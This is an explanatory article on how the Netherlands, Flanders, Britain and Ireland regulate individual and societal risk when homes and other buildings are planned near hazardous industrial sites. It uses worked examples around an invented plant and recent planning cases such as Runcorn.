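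The homes also restrict what the plant can do later. Suppose they are built and the company wants more tanker deliveries, which would raise the frequency of accident A from 2 × 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 and the risk at X to 1.1 × 10^-6. The permit authority would have to refuse the change or require another safety measure. If X had remained an empty field with no homes in the zoning plan, the same increase would not have breached the limit there.

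When the government discussed large groups of people near hazardous sites, it said that new building nearby should preferably not lead to stricter permit conditions for companies. However, the limit value does not protect a company that was there first. Article 24 gave some temporary relief to companies with permits from before the decree. If their plants already caused a risk between 10^-6 and 10^-5 at a home, they could change their operations as long as the risk did not rise, though the clean-up deadlines still applied.

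### One contour around an industrial area

Article 14 allows the permit authority and the planning authority to jointly fix a safety contour in advance, around either one complex site or an industrial area with several. The location-based risk on the contour may be at most 10^-6 when they fix it. They can draw it further out than the calculated contour to leave room for expected growth. They can also consider the combined risk of several plants, which the ordinary limit value does not cover.

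Once the contour is in place, the authority deciding on a permit must keep the risk at the contour within the limit, and the usual test at individual buildings inside it no longer applies. In return, planners may allow vulnerable and less vulnerable buildings inside the contour only if they have a functional link with the plants or the area. This condition also applies when the authorities first fix the contour, so they cannot draw it around an existing housing estate.

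If they drew such a contour some way beyond X, the company could increase its deliveries as in the example above, provided that the risk on the contour stayed at or below 10^-6. The developer could not build homes at X, even if the valve reduced the risk there to 0.9 × 10^-6, but would know early on that the land was unavailable. However, such a contour can keep land free of homes for an expansion that never happens.

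A municipality can also use its zoning plan to reserve space around a single plant without setting a safety contour. The company still needs the permit authority to approve any expansion that would use that space.

### The rules since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the Bevi on 1 January 2024. Most of the rules on location-based risk are now in the Living Environment (Quality) Decree (Bkl). The text that took effect that day, Overheid.nl's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, combines a 2018 decree with more than twenty later amendments. Chapter 5 contains instructions to municipalities about their environment plans, which replaced zoning plans, so the national rules still apply to builders through municipalities.

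Stibbe's *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, an explanation by a Dutch law firm, sets out how the main articles fit together:

- **Article 5.6** defines location-based risk in much the same way as the Bevi did.
- **Article 5.7** makes 10^-6 a year the limit value for vulnerable and very vulnerable buildings and for vulnerable locations. Article 5.8 has municipalities apply it as a distance from the hazardous activity.
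- **Article 5.9** allows exceptions to the limit value, but only under conditions stated in the decree.
- **Article 5.11** sets 10^-6 as the standard value, the new name for the target value, for less vulnerable buildings and locations. Municipalities can depart from it more easily.
- **Article 8.12(2)** allows the authority to grant an environmental permit only if the activity meets the limit value.

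The outcome for the homes at X would therefore be the same under the Bkl. At a risk of 2.5 × 10^-6 the municipality would have to refuse them unless an exception applied, and at 0.9 × 10^-6 the limit value would no longer prevent them.

The new class of very vulnerable buildings is for people who cannot get themselves to safety in time. It includes hospital wards, homes with round-the-clock care, children's day care, primary schools and prison cells, according to Annex VI of the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (working text of May 2024 from IPLO, the government information point). Secondary schools remain in the vulnerable class. The individual-risk limit is the same for both classes, so any extra protection has to come from other rules, such as those for focus areas. The annex also adds sites for outdoor events, as vulnerable locations if the events have 5,000 people or more and as less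 vulnerable locations if they are smaller.

Annex VII gives the distances. Under the Bevi they were in a ministerial regulation, but many are now in the decree itself, so the government has to amend the decree to change them. These are some examples:

| Activity | What the distance depends on | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Propane tank above ground, 20 to 50 m³ | Yearly throughput: up to 100 m³ / 100 to 300 m³ / 300 to 600 m³ | 25 / 35 / 55 m |
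| Propane tank underground, 13 to 50 m³ | The same three bands | 25 / 30 / 40 m |
| Ammonia cooling system, 8,000 to 10,000 kg, with a wide liquid pipe and a high working temperature | Ammonia equipment indoors / separator vessel and pipes outdoors | 65 / 110 m |
| Store for packaged chemicals, 600 to 900 m², with low nitrogen content | Automatic foam using indoor air / automatic sprinklers / company fire brigade putting out the fire on the spot | 20 / 50 / 630 m |
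| Hydrogen filling station | Hydrogen from a pipeline or made on site / delivered by tanker | 30 / 35 m |
| Store for more than 100,000 kg of certain mineral fertilisers | No further distinction | 60 m |

Most of these distances depend on things that a permit can specify and an inspector can check. For example, an operator might want to put a 40 m³ propane tank above ground, 40 metres from a house. The distance is 25 metres for a throughput of 90 m³ a year but 55 metres for 350 m³, which would put the house inside it. The authority can approve the tank if the permit caps the yearly throughput at 100 m³, or even at 300 m³, where the distance is 35 metres. Above 600 m³ the table no longer applies and the operator needs a calculation.

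The required distance can depend heavily on the type of fire protection. For the chemical store in the table, replacing a company fire brigade with an automatic foam system reduces the distance from 630 to 20 metres. A plan that allows homes 100 metres away would therefore be lawful only while the store has suitable automatic equipment.

The distances in the ammonia rules assume a real counterpart to the invented shut-off valve, a safeguard that stops the pump and cuts off the ammonia if the pump's discharge pipe breaks. If a system with outdoor pipes lacks this safeguard, the distance increases by 30 metres, so the outdoor system in the table would need 140 metres instead of 110.

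Some hazardous activities do not need a permit, so such conditions cannot be written into one. IPLO lists LPG refuelling as one of these activities and refers to another decree, the Living Environment (Activities) Decree, for its individual-risk distance. That decree contains general rules for installations, so requirements on equipment or throughput have to come from it.

For major-accident sites, Annex VII gives no fixed distance and requires a calculation instead. Cooling systems with 10,000 kg or more of ammonia also need a calculation, but if the result is shorter than the standard table distance for the same working temperature and layout, the table distance applies.

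## Does exceeding a societal-risk line lead to refusal?

Under the Bevi, an authority could approve a plant or new homes even when the societal risk exceeded the Dutch line, as long as it justified the decision. At the invented plant, for example, once the company has fitted the shut-off valve, the location-based risk at point X is 0.9 × 10^-6 a year, which meets the limit value for homes. But accident B, which kills 150 people, still happens once in a million years on average, while the line allows accidents with 100 or more deaths only once in ten million years.

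### Why the line stayed outside the law

The Dutch government originally had norms for both individual and societal risk, which the memorandum in the Staatsblad traces to a policy paper on LPG from the parliamentary year 1983–84. After 1992, the government revised parts of the policy in consultation with parliament. When it wrote the Bevi, it gave legal force only to the values for location-based risk. The line for societal risk remained an orientation value, which the memorandum describes as outside the law.

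The government's reason was that a binding norm, whether a frequency or a maximum number of people per hectare, caused practical problems, especially in the rules of a zoning plan. A zoning plan sets what owners may build on a particular plot, and each plot lies either inside or outside a contour for location-based risk. Group risk has no such contour because it depends on how many people are present on all the plots together, so owners cannot tell from their own building plans whether the total is too high.

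The government presented this arrangement as provisional. It promised to decide by 2005 how the law could regulate group risk, and it described the duty to justify as a first step toward a possible legal value. However, the line was still only an orientation value in the rules for 2023, according to *Gebiedsgericht beoordelingskader Seveso* (Scheres and Mentink, 2024), a consultants' study for the Flemish government.

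### What an authority had to explain

Article 12 of the Bevi applied to environmental permits and Article 13 to zoning plans. Both required the authority to state:

- the density of people in the influence area and, for a zoning plan, the density expected under the plan
- the group risk, and how much a change to the plant or the new buildings contributed to it, compared with the orientation value at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths
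- the possible and planned measures to reduce the group risk in the near future
- how the emergency services could prepare for a disaster and limit its size
- how people in the area could get to safety.

For a zoning plan, the authority also had to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of alternatives with a lower group risk. Before deciding on a plan or a permit, it had to give the regional fire service a chance to advise on the group risk and emergency preparations, but neither article gave the fire service a veto.

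The comparison for homes at X depends on how many people move in. The table's last column assumes the large estate from the first section, which adds 100 deaths to each accident.

| Deaths, N or more | Orientation value (per year) | Plant with valve | Plant with valve and estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 100 | 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 0 | 0 |

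Before anyone builds at X, the plant passes at 10 deaths but is already ten times above the line at 100. The valve does not reduce that excess, because only accident B kills that many people. With the estate, the plant would be thirty times above the line at 100 deaths, because accident A would then kill 112. A few homes that added five deaths to each accident would not change any figure in the table.

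The three comparison points can also understate how far the risk exceeds the line. At 150 deaths, the line is at 4.4 × 10^-8 a year, and the frequency of accident B is more than twenty times that.

The municipality could still allow the homes. It might argue that the permit requires the valve, that no other site is available, and that a second access road would let residents leave quickly and fire engines get in. The Bevi did not specify how strong these reasons had to be. Article 13 required a proper justification whether or not a plan exceeded the line, so exceeding it did not in itself breach the article.

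Authorities did not always need an FN curve, because for common installations a government manual gave the number of people per hectare at which the orientation value was met. The memorandum stated that leaving out road users could make the calculated group risk too low, and told authorities to allow for this in planning and emergency preparations. The justification had to include workers at a neighbouring hazardous company.

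According to Scheres and Mentink, only a small share of the major-accident sites in the Netherlands exceeded the orientation value. They also summarise a 2010 evaluation, done for the environment ministry, that found three weaknesses in the duty. Authorities were unsure what the duty was meant to achieve, and they treated group risk as less urgent than other subjects. Parts of the justification also did not fit into a zoning plan or any other decision, so nobody could guarantee that the promised measures would happen. In the example, a permit can require the valve, but the municipality might never build the second access road it promised. The ministry decided to change the policy after the evaluation, although the duty was only about five years old.

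### Focus areas since 2024

The new approach starts from the focus area, the zone around a hazardous activity where people indoors may lack protection from fire, explosion or a toxic cloud without extra measures. Stibbe explains that a focus area applies by law as soon as the activity begins, and the municipality does not have to include it in its environment plan.

Under Annex VII of the Bkl, the explosion focus area for a gas storage tank of up to 50 m³ with a yearly throughput of up to 600 m³ extends 160 metres from the filling point and the above-ground tank. For an above-ground propane tank of 20 to 50 m³ with the same throughput limit, the individual-risk distance is at most 55 metres. Between the two distances, the individual-risk limit does not prevent homes, but the municipality must consider what an explosion would do to them.

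Fire and explosion focus areas are smaller than the influence areas in which authorities previously had to justify group risk, though toxic-cloud focus areas are not always smaller. The government chose to limit the duty to justify group risk to the areas that matter most for the justification.

Three articles determine what a municipality does inside these areas:

- **Article 5.12** distinguishes the fire, explosion and toxic-cloud focus areas.
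- **Article 5.14** lets the municipality designate all or part of a fire or explosion focus area as an area with extra building requirements. New and replacement buildings there must meet additional rules on matters such as fire resistance and escape routes, or provide equivalent protection.
- **Article 5.15** requires the municipality to take group risk into account when its environment plan allows vulnerable, very vulnerable or less vulnerable buildings and locations in a focus area.

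Designation under Article 5.14 is the default. A municipality can leave out part or all of the area if it gives good reasons, for example that existing measures already provide enough protection. It cannot designate a toxic-cloud focus area, so these building requirements do not cover toxic clouds, which can spread further than the other hazards on a still night.

According to Stibbe, the simplest way to comply with Article 5.15 is to keep vulnerable buildings out of the focus area. If the municipality does allow them, it must ensure that there are measures to limit either the effects or the likelihood of an accident, such as a channel that catches leaking flammable liquid before it reaches a building. Scheres and Mentink read the rules as weaker and think a municipality could end up taking no measures in a focus area.

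The FN curve and the orientation value are no longer in the legislation. Scheres and Mentink write that, under Article 5.15, a municipality considers whether an accident could claim ten or more victims, and that it can use population data or reasoned estimates without calculating a probability. Stibbe defines group risk as a yearly probability of death for a group of ten or more. Both accounts can be correct if the definition refers to a probability that nobody has to calculate. Authorities can keep the calculation in their own policy. For example, the 2023 provincial policy rule on justifying group risk in permits includes a definition of calculated group risk.

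Suppose accident B is an explosion and X lies in the plant's explosion focus area. The municipality must still take group risk into account before it allows homes, and it can apply the extra building requirements. It no longer has to report that the plant is ten times above the line at 100 deaths. If the company later applies to expand, the permit authority must check the individual-risk limit but no longer has to justify the change in the FN curve.

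### How the Utrecht region uses the new rules

Local authorities can set the details themselves. For example, a 2026 joint policy for the ODRU-gemeenten, municipalities in the Utrecht region that share an environmental service, aims to preserve the pre-2024 level of protection while leaving room for new housing and the energy transition. It treats industrial estates differently depending on their existing activities.

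| Area | New or expanded hazardous activity | How far its focus area may extend |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial estate with heavy hazardous activities | Allowed | To the edge of the estate, or over public green space, water, roads or another industrial estate |
| Industrial estate with light hazardous activities | Allowed unless the activity is heavy | The same |
| Other areas | Not allowed unless the area needs the activity to function | Decided case by case |

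On the first two types of estate, the 10^-6 contour may extend beyond the company's own plot only over public green space, water or roads. The policy suggests that municipalities could class activities as heavy if they need a permit and light if they don't.

These rules could be stricter than the orientation value. If a municipality adopted them as fixed rules in its environment plan, a new plant whose explosion focus area covered a row of houses beside the estate would break them, even if an explosion was very unlikely. Under the Bevi, the authority could have approved the same plant if it gave a justification and the houses met the individual-risk limit.

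The joint policy does not by itself bind anyone in this way. Each municipality has to turn it into fixed rules or into open standards that leave room for judgement. A municipality also has limited control over the largest plants, because the province decides on their permits and can approve a plant that the environment plan excludes. In that case, the municipality has to rely on its rights to advise and to give or withhold consent.

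One reason for a joint policy was to treat developers and residents equally across the region. Under local discretion, two similar housing plans could have different outcomes on either side of a municipal boundary. Without a joint policy, the environmental service and the emergency services might also have had to work with 15 different policies.

### Flanders: a guide value used as a pass mark

The FN criterion in Flanders, Belgium, has no more formal force than the Dutch orientation value had, but authorities there often treat it as a limit. It applies when a company wants to build or change a major-accident site. The line, F = 10^-2/N², is ten times higher than the Dutch one and stops at 1,000 deaths. Any chance of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people exceeds the criterion, even if the accident is expected less than once in a billion years. The Dutch, by contrast, ignored group risks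 below 10^-9 a year.

The criterion comes from a code of good practice. According to Scheres and Mentink, the code says the criterion is not a norm, and official guidance lets a company justify exceeding it. They also report that authorities nonetheless use the guide value as a norm when deciding on permits. *Risk based zoning and controls on Domino-effects*, a presentation by the Flemish government official Schaerlaekens (2025), similarly says that the licensing authority has some discretion but that the criteria are "Often used as pass or fail". The two accounts are not independent, because Schaerlaekens commissioned Scheres and Mentink's study for the government. His presentation also does not give a number of refusals. The accounts do show that authorities can treat a societal-risk line as a limit even when the law does not make it one.

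The invented plant would narrowly fail the Flemish criterion even with the valve, because accident B's frequency is a little more than twice the limit of 4.4 × 10^-7 a year for 150 deaths.

Schaerlaekens objects that this treats the space below the line like a bucket that each new development helps to fill. Suppose accident B would kill 90 people instead of 150. The line is at 1.2 × 10^-6 a year for 90 deaths, so the plant passes. One building project then adds nine potential deaths, and the plant still passes at 99. A second project adds only three, but at 102 deaths the line is at 9.6 × 10^-7 a year, so the plant fails. The second project is blamed for exceeding the line, though the first added three times as many potential deaths.

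In practice, the company may bear the consequences of homes built nearby. Flemish consultants calculate group risk when a company applies for a permit or revises its safety report, which it does every five years, and by then the homes may already be there. The company has almost no control over how many people move in. Developers also face uncertainty, because the same building on the same plot could be acceptable one year but not the next.

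A strict limit on societal risk is harder to defend because the population count depends on the consultant's judgement. Flemish consultants have a lot of freedom in deciding whom to include, and spatial plans are often too general to show how many people might live or work in an area. Two consultants could therefore disagree about whether the same plant exceeds the line.

Scheres and Mentink recommend keeping group risk in safety reports for information only and removing the cut-off at 1,000 deaths. They think it is too early to stop calculating group risk for the sites themselves. For new buildings nearby, they propose zones based on individual-risk contours from 10^-5 to 10^-9 a year and five levels of vulnerability, with a separate level for developments of more than 1,000 people. The zone and vulnerability level together determine whether a development is far enough away, needs an explicit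 justification or is normally inadvisable.

For the largest developments, the justification can include a comparison of the group risk the project adds with the Dutch line, 10^-3/N². This would measure each project by its own contribution, so a small project would no longer fail because of earlier development by others. Schaerlaekens planned to introduce the new framework in July 2026.

### Should a societal limit bind?

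Without a binding societal limit, an authority can approve ten housing projects outside the 10^-6 contour, each with a reasonable justification, and end up with a town where one explosion could kill hundreds. A binding limit would require the authority to stop approving projects at some point. In the Dutch evaluation of 2010, authorities that had to explain the group risk often did not see it as urgent, which supports the argument for a binding limit.

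A limit on frequency also gives companies a reason to make large accidents rarer. Scheres and Mentink count this as an advantage of the old Dutch method, in which a company could reduce an accident's frequency below the cut-off of 10^-9 a year. They criticise the current system because it no longer considers how likely a major accident is to disrupt society. A focus area shows the municipality where an explosion could harm people indoors, but not whether to expect one every ten thousand years or every ten million.

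The main argument for discretion is that a fixed limit can require large changes for reasons unrelated to the application. If the Dutch line were binding, the limit for accident B at its present frequency would be 31 deaths. To comply, the company would have to make the accident more than twenty times rarer, or about 120 of its potential victims would have to live or work elsewhere. Until one of these happened, the municipality would have to refuse even one more home that an accident could reach. The Dutch policy behind the Bevi let authorities weigh an activity's benefits and the available alternatives, so they could accept a small increase in risk in exchange for homes the town badly needed.

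Much of the trouble in Flanders, however, comes from how authorities apply the line. They judge the latest application on the total risk, and they have no firm rules for counting people. Planners could reduce the first problem by deciding in advance how many people each zone may hold, so that owners would know their share before buying land or designing a building. Standard counting rules like those in the Netherlands would reduce the second.

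The Dutch government rejected binding density limits because they were difficult to write into zoning plans, even though its own manual already converted the orientation value into people per hectare for common installations. The conversion suggests that a binding limit is workable for new development around those installations. Such a limit would be much harder to apply to a plant like the hypothetical one, which exceeds the line because of people who already live nearby.

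## How does HSE turn three contours into advice on a planning application?

Britain has no national limit value for homes near hazardous sites. When someone applies to build near one, HSE tells the planning authority whether it advises against permission on safety grounds, and the authority decides. HSE's advice usually depends on which risk zone the development is in, how many people will use it, and how vulnerable they are.

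### From a consent to three zones

A site operator who wants to keep dangerous substances above threshold quantities must first get hazardous substances consent from a public authority, usually the local planning authority. The authority has to consult HSE, which considers the danger to people nearby and advises whether to grant consent.

HSE can also propose conditions that go beyond the operator's duties under health and safety law. In its account of the method, HSE gives the examples of the authority limiting which substances the site may store, or requiring the operator to have a substance delivered by tanker instead of storing it on site. HSE takes these conditions into account when it calculates the risk, so they also affect neighbouring land. A site that may not store a toxic gas in bulk would normally have smaller zones than one that may.

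HSE then calculates the risk from the full quantity that the consent allows. It obtains relevant details that the consent does not cover from the site, such as the number of tanker deliveries and the pipe diameters. It picks a representative set of accidents and uses local weather data. It generally assumes that the surrounding land is flat, though it can allow for rough ground. It also assumes that the operator has taken all reasonably practicable precautions, so the result is the risk that remains after them.

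The contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm of a dangerous dose or worse divide the land into three zones:

- **Inner zone:** from the site to the 10 cpm contour
- **Middle zone:** between 10 and 1 cpm
- **Outer zone:** between 1 and 0.3 cpm.

The outermost contour marks the consultation distance, the area within which the planning authority must consult HSE on specified developments, including homes, shops above 250 m², offices above 500 m², industrial floor space above 750 m² and major transport links. It must also consult HSE if a proposal would materially increase the number of people working in or visiting the area.

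At point X, outside the hypothetical plant from the first section, a typical resident's risk of receiving a dangerous dose was 0.9 cpm, which puts X in the outer zone. Under its matrix, HSE would not object to homes there, but a Dutch municipality would have to refuse them.

### Sensitivity levels and the matrix

HSE gives each development a sensitivity level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is for a normal working population, the least sensitive group because workers are usually fit and their employer can organise them in an emergency. Level 2 is for the general public, including people at home. Level 3 is for vulnerable people, such as children and hospital patients, and level 4 is for large developments for vulnerable people and very large outdoor events. HSE also moves small developments down a level and large ones up.

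| Development | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 or 2 homes | 3 to 30 homes, at up to 40 per hectare | More than 30 homes, or 3 or more at a higher density | None |
| Ordinary workplaces | Fewer than 100 people in each building and fewer than 3 occupied storeys | 100 or more people in any building, or 3 or more occupied storeys | None | None |
| Hotels and hostels | Fewer than 10 beds | 10 to 100 beds | More than 100 beds | None |
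| Shops, restaurants and other indoor public places | Under 250 m² | 250 to 5,000 m² | Over 5,000 m² | None |
| Outdoor public places | Landscaped areas, allotments and similar land with few people | Up to 100 people at a time | More than 100 and up to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Schools and nurseries, day care only | None | None | Site of up to 1.4 hectares | Larger site |
| Hospitals and homes with 24-hour care | None | None | Site of up to 0.25 hectares | Larger site |

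Workplaces designed specifically for disabled people are an exception and are classed as level 3. HSE still adjusts the list, adding landscaped and other low-density outdoor areas in October 2024, and cycle paths, bridleways and footpaths in April 2025.

The matrix combines the level with the zone:

| Sensitivity level | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
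| 2 | Advise against | Do not advise against | Do not advise against |
| 3 | Advise against | Advise against | Do not advise against |
| 4 | Advise against | Advise against | Advise against |

A few cases show how it works:

- **25 homes at 35 per hectare in the middle zone.** This is level 2, so HSE does not advise against it.
- **40 homes at the same density in the middle zone.** The number of homes is above 30, which makes it level 3, and HSE advises against it.
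- **A day school on 1.5 hectares in the outer zone.** The site is larger than 1.4 hectares, which makes it level 4, and HSE advises against it.
- **Two homes in the inner zone.** This is level 1, so HSE does not advise against it, even though the yearly chance of a dangerous dose there is above 10 in a million.

If the developer in the first case tried to save land by putting the same 25 homes on half a hectare, the density would rise to 50 per hectare, the development would move to level 3, and HSE would object.

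In most cases, an online program called the Planning Advice Web App applies the tables. The planning authority draws the site on a map and states what will go where. According to HSE's user guide, the program then produces the advice automatically, and staff review the case only if the program cannot process it. Developers can also use the program to check for free whether a site is inside a consultation zone, or pay to find out what HSE would advise about a particular scheme.

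### Awkward sites

Many developments do not fit neatly into one zone or one row of the table, so HSE has extra rules for them.

When a site crosses a zone boundary, HSE normally treats all of a development type, such as housing, as lying in the innermost zone it touches. It uses the outermost zone instead if less than 10% of the area for that type is inside the inner boundary, or if the part inside contains only features such as gardens, parking, open space and access roads. If 8% of a housing site is in the inner zone and the rest is in the middle zone, HSE treats it all as middle-zone housing. At 12%, HSE would treat it all as inner-zone housing and would object to 25 homes. The developer could avoid this by moving the homes back and using the strip nearest the plant as open space.

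HSE does not count buildings that are entirely outside the consultation distance. Suppose a long site starts in the middle zone and ends beyond the outer zone, with 12 of its 40 homes entirely outside the consultation distance. HSE counts only the other 28, so the housing is at level 2 and HSE does not object.

**Several hazardous sites.** If a development is within the zones of more than one plant or pipeline, HSE uses the most restrictive zone. It does not add up the risks, and neither do the Dutch authorities in their ordinary test. HSE therefore treats a home exposed to 0.8 cpm from each of two plants as being in the outer zone.

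When an application mixes uses, HSE adds together all the buildings of one type, such as a cinema, a library and some shops, and finds the level for that type. It then checks each type separately. If it objects to any one type, it advises against the whole application, so a developer may have to drop a nursery to get a favourable answer for an office park.

HSE can treat an extension as one level lower than the existing development if it is of the same type and adds no more than 10% to the number of people there. For example, a small school is normally at level 3, which HSE advises against in the middle zone, but HSE would treat a new classroom for 8% more pupils as level 2 and not advise against it. In the inner zone, HSE would still advise against the classroom, because it advises against level 2 there as well. A new housing estate does not count as an extension of the estate next door.

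HSE makes no allowance for temporary permissions. It assesses a school that will stand for five years in the same way as a permanent one.

### How far the levels replace a societal-risk calculation

HSE does not draw an FN curve for an ordinary planning application, but its sensitivity levels partly serve the same purpose by making the advice stricter as the number of people rises. HSE puts large hospitals and outdoor events in level 4 because, although the risk to each individual may be small, society is more concerned about so many people being harmed at once.

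Using a table lets a developer find the result before buying the land, without hiring a consultant. It also prevents consultants from reaching different answers by counting the population differently, which can happen in Flanders.

However, the levels change at only a few thresholds. Housing never rises above level 3, so HSE would not advise against either 40 or 4,000 homes in an outer zone. At X, the large estate from the first section made accidents with 100 or more deaths eleven times as frequent, but the matrix would still return "do not advise against". It also gives the same answer for two plants with identical contours, even if one could kill ten times as many people in a single accident.

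Developers also have an incentive to design around thresholds. For schools, HSE uses site area instead of the number of pupils. In Halton, in north-west England, Halebank Parish Council wrote that HSE changed its advice from "advise against" to "do not advise against" after the land reserved for a school fell below 1.4 hectares. A smaller site often means a smaller school, but a school with more storeys could hold as many pupils on less land.

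A developer could also split 60 homes in a middle zone into two applications for 30 homes each. Each application would be level 2 and get no objection, although HSE would advise against a single application for all 60. The Web App cannot take earlier applications into account. England's planning guidance therefore tells authorities to watch for gradual building in the zones and for large schemes split into small ones, and to consult HSE about them.

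### The scaled risk integral

HSE also has a numerical method for comparing developments, the scaled risk integral (SRI). It needs much less information than an FN curve:

SRI = P × R × T / A, where P = (n + n²) / 2

In the formula, n is the number of people at the development, R is their average individual risk in cpm, T is the fraction of time they are present, and A is the area in hectares. The square of n makes the result rise faster than the number of people, which gives some extra weight to large accidents. Dividing by the area raises the result for dense developments, where a single cloud or blast is more likely to reach everyone.

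A development of 40 homes at 35 per hectare, with 2.5 residents per home, houses 100 people on 1.14 hectares. The risk in this example is 1 cpm, and if we assume all 100 places are always occupied, T is 1. P is (100 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,050, and the SRI is about 4,400. The SRI has no natural unit and is meaningful only when compared with that of another development. The table compares developments using the same assumptions about residents.

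| Development | Risk | SRI, rounded | Answer from the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 homes on 0.71 hectares, far edge of the middle zone | 1 cpm | 2,800 | Do not advise against |
| 40 homes on 1.14 hectares, far edge of the middle zone | 1 cpm | 4,400 | Advise against |
| 25 homes on 0.71 hectares, near edge of the middle zone | 10 cpm | 28,000 | Do not advise against |
| 545 homes on 23.3 hectares, outer zone | 0.5 cpm | 20,000 | Do not advise against |

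The two methods can rank developments differently. The 25 homes beside the inner zone score six times as high as the 40 homes at the far edge of the middle zone, but under the matrix HSE would advise against only the 40, because the risk varies tenfold across the middle zone and the matrix applies the same rule throughout it. The 545 homes score more than four times as high as the 40 because the score keeps rising with the number of people, while the matrix result stops changing above a certain size.

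The SRI does not by itself solve the problem of split applications. Two neighbouring schemes of 30 homes, each at 40 homes per hectare and 1 cpm, score 3,800 each but about 7,600 together. An authority would see the higher figure only if somebody calculated it for the combined site.

### Ireland's draft adds a number for societal risk

Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) uses a matrix modelled on the British one, but its draft guidance of March 2026 adds a separate check on societal risk. HSA's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* sets the contours at 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm, based on the risk of death instead of a dangerous dose. The calculation assumes a resident who is always present and spends 90% of the time indoors. Under the earlier assumptions about shelter at X, the Irish figure would be 0.7 cpm, which again puts X in the outer zone.

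For societal risk, HSA starts with the expectation value, which is the frequency of an accident in cpm multiplied by the number of deaths. The sum over all accidents is the potential loss of life, expressed per million years. An accident that kills 120 people with a frequency of 1 cpm and one that kills 12 people with a frequency of 10 cpm both have an expectation value of 120.

The draft sets several thresholds:

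- **Above 10,000:** HSA always advises against the proposal.
- **Between 100 and 10,000:** the operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Above 450, this has to include an FN curve.
- **Above 2,000 at a new development near a hazardous site:** HSA requires further assessment, with an FN curve and the total expectation value.

The top figure matches HSE's criterion in R2P2, since 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year (200 cpm) gives 50 × 200 = 10,000. HSA draws its upper FN line through the same point with a slope of -1 and sets its lower line a hundred times lower. The draft is somewhat inconsistent about when a curve is needed, because another passage requires one whenever the risk falls between the two lines.

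The invented plant has an expectation value of 10 × 12 + 1 × 150 = 270. The large estate would add 100 deaths to both accidents, raising the expectation value by 1,100. This increase is below 2,000, so that threshold would not trigger an FN curve for the estate, even though the plant would then be at 110 times the old Dutch line at 100 deaths. HSA can still look further, because under the draft, especially large or sensitive developments are expected to have a societal-risk evaluation.

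The draft also adds a section on cumulative risk, under which HSA may advise against a development that is acceptable alone if several similar ones beside it would make the total risk unacceptable, or if a developer has divided a large scheme into phases. It intends to use judgement in these cases and cites HSE's scaled risk integral as one method. It expects small, dense developments to cause more difficulty than large, spread-out ones.

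HSE and HSA now differ on who applies the method. HSE has automated most of its advice. HSA originally expected planning authorities to interpret general advice themselves, but its *Public Consultation* document explains that this has not happened in practice. HSA therefore proposes to keep giving advice on each site when an authority asks for it.

### What happens when an authority disagrees

HSE cannot refuse planning permission or hazardous substances consent. The authority must take HSE's advice into account, along with housing need, jobs and other planning matters. England's guidance says an authority should not override an HSE objection "without the most careful consideration".

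In a case against Tandridge District Council, reported in 1999, the court likewise held that local authorities are not bound by the technical advice of statutory bodies such as HSE but should give it "great weight". An authority therefore needs to understand an HSE objection and have reasons for overriding it. If it refuses permission instead, the developer can appeal. HSE cites a 2000 external review of appeal decisions, which found that the decisions largely upheld its risk policies.

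An authority in England or Wales that intends to grant permission against HSE's advice should tell HSE and allow it 21 days to consider the case. HSE can then ask ministers to call the application in, which means ministers decide it themselves. In Scotland, the authority must notify ministers, who ask for HSE's view.

HSE requests a call-in only in cases of "exceptional concern". Its policy on HSE's website lists the factors it weighs:

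- how many people would be exposed, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be there each day
- whether they would be outdoors during a fire or toxic release, or indoors during an explosion
- how close the development is to the hazard
- how carefully the authority has considered the advice
- whether the authority has allowed other development against HSE's advice nearby.

No single factor usually decides whether HSE requests a call-in, and HSE has no fixed threshold for the number of people at risk. Significant housing in the inner zone will often be enough to prompt a request. If HSE is satisfied that the authority understands the risk, it normally takes no further action, but its objection remains on record. Sometimes the parties find another solution. In one case, an application for a smaller school further away replaced one for a school in a middle zone.

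HSE advises against permission in fewer than 300 of about 3,000 consultations a year. This figure does not measure how much building the advice prevents, because it does not show how many unsuitable schemes developers changed or dropped after checking the Web App, or how often authorities override HSE's objections.

Councils have both followed and overridden HSE's advice in individual cases. TheBusinessDesk's *Council backs homes plan despite safety fears* reports that Cheshire West and Chester Council planned to approve 48 homes at Rudheath, near Northwich, over HSE's objection. The site was close to a chlorine plant and an ethylene site. The council argued that the chlorine plant no longer operated and that it was taking steps to remove the plant's hazardous substances consent. HSE still based its calculation on the full quantity the consent allowed. The applicant for the homes also owned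 the chemical works.

At Thornton Science Park, by contrast, a university wanted to teach inside the inner zone of the Stanlow oil refinery. HSE advised that the risk was too high for an educational establishment. The Chester Chronicle reported that the planning committee weighed this advice against the faculty's economic benefits and refused the application, and that the university appealed.

### A call-in at Runcorn

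The developer SOG Ltd recently challenged this advice after proposing up to 545 homes at Heath Park, a business park in Runcorn on higher ground near a large chemical complex. HSE objected because the site was in its inner zone. It would have objected in the middle zone too, because the scheme had more than 30 homes. SOG replied that HSE's data were "30 years out of date" and that a chlorine leak would not endanger the site, according to the BBC's *HSE warns over building homes near chemical plant*.

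The local authority, Halton Borough Council, supported the scheme. Its own policy normally allowed development where the risk of death from hazardous sites was below 10 cpm. HSE's inner contour uses the same number, but for the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, which most people survive, so the council's line would normally be closer to the plant. The council's planning document also did not explicitly consider societal risk.

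About 14% of Halton's population lived in one of HSE's consultation zones. In support of the homes, the council and the developer argued that the population in those zones would probably keep falling if nobody could build there, which would put local shops and services at risk.

The housing secretary called the application in on 19 September 2024. An inspector held an inquiry in autumn 2025, mostly behind closed doors because the safety evidence raised national security concerns. On 9 March 2026 the planning minister refused permission. The decision letter from the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2026) accepts much of the criticism of the numbers. It calls HSE's consultation zones "discredited" and treats the council's zone the same way, which left no agreed baseline for the risk.

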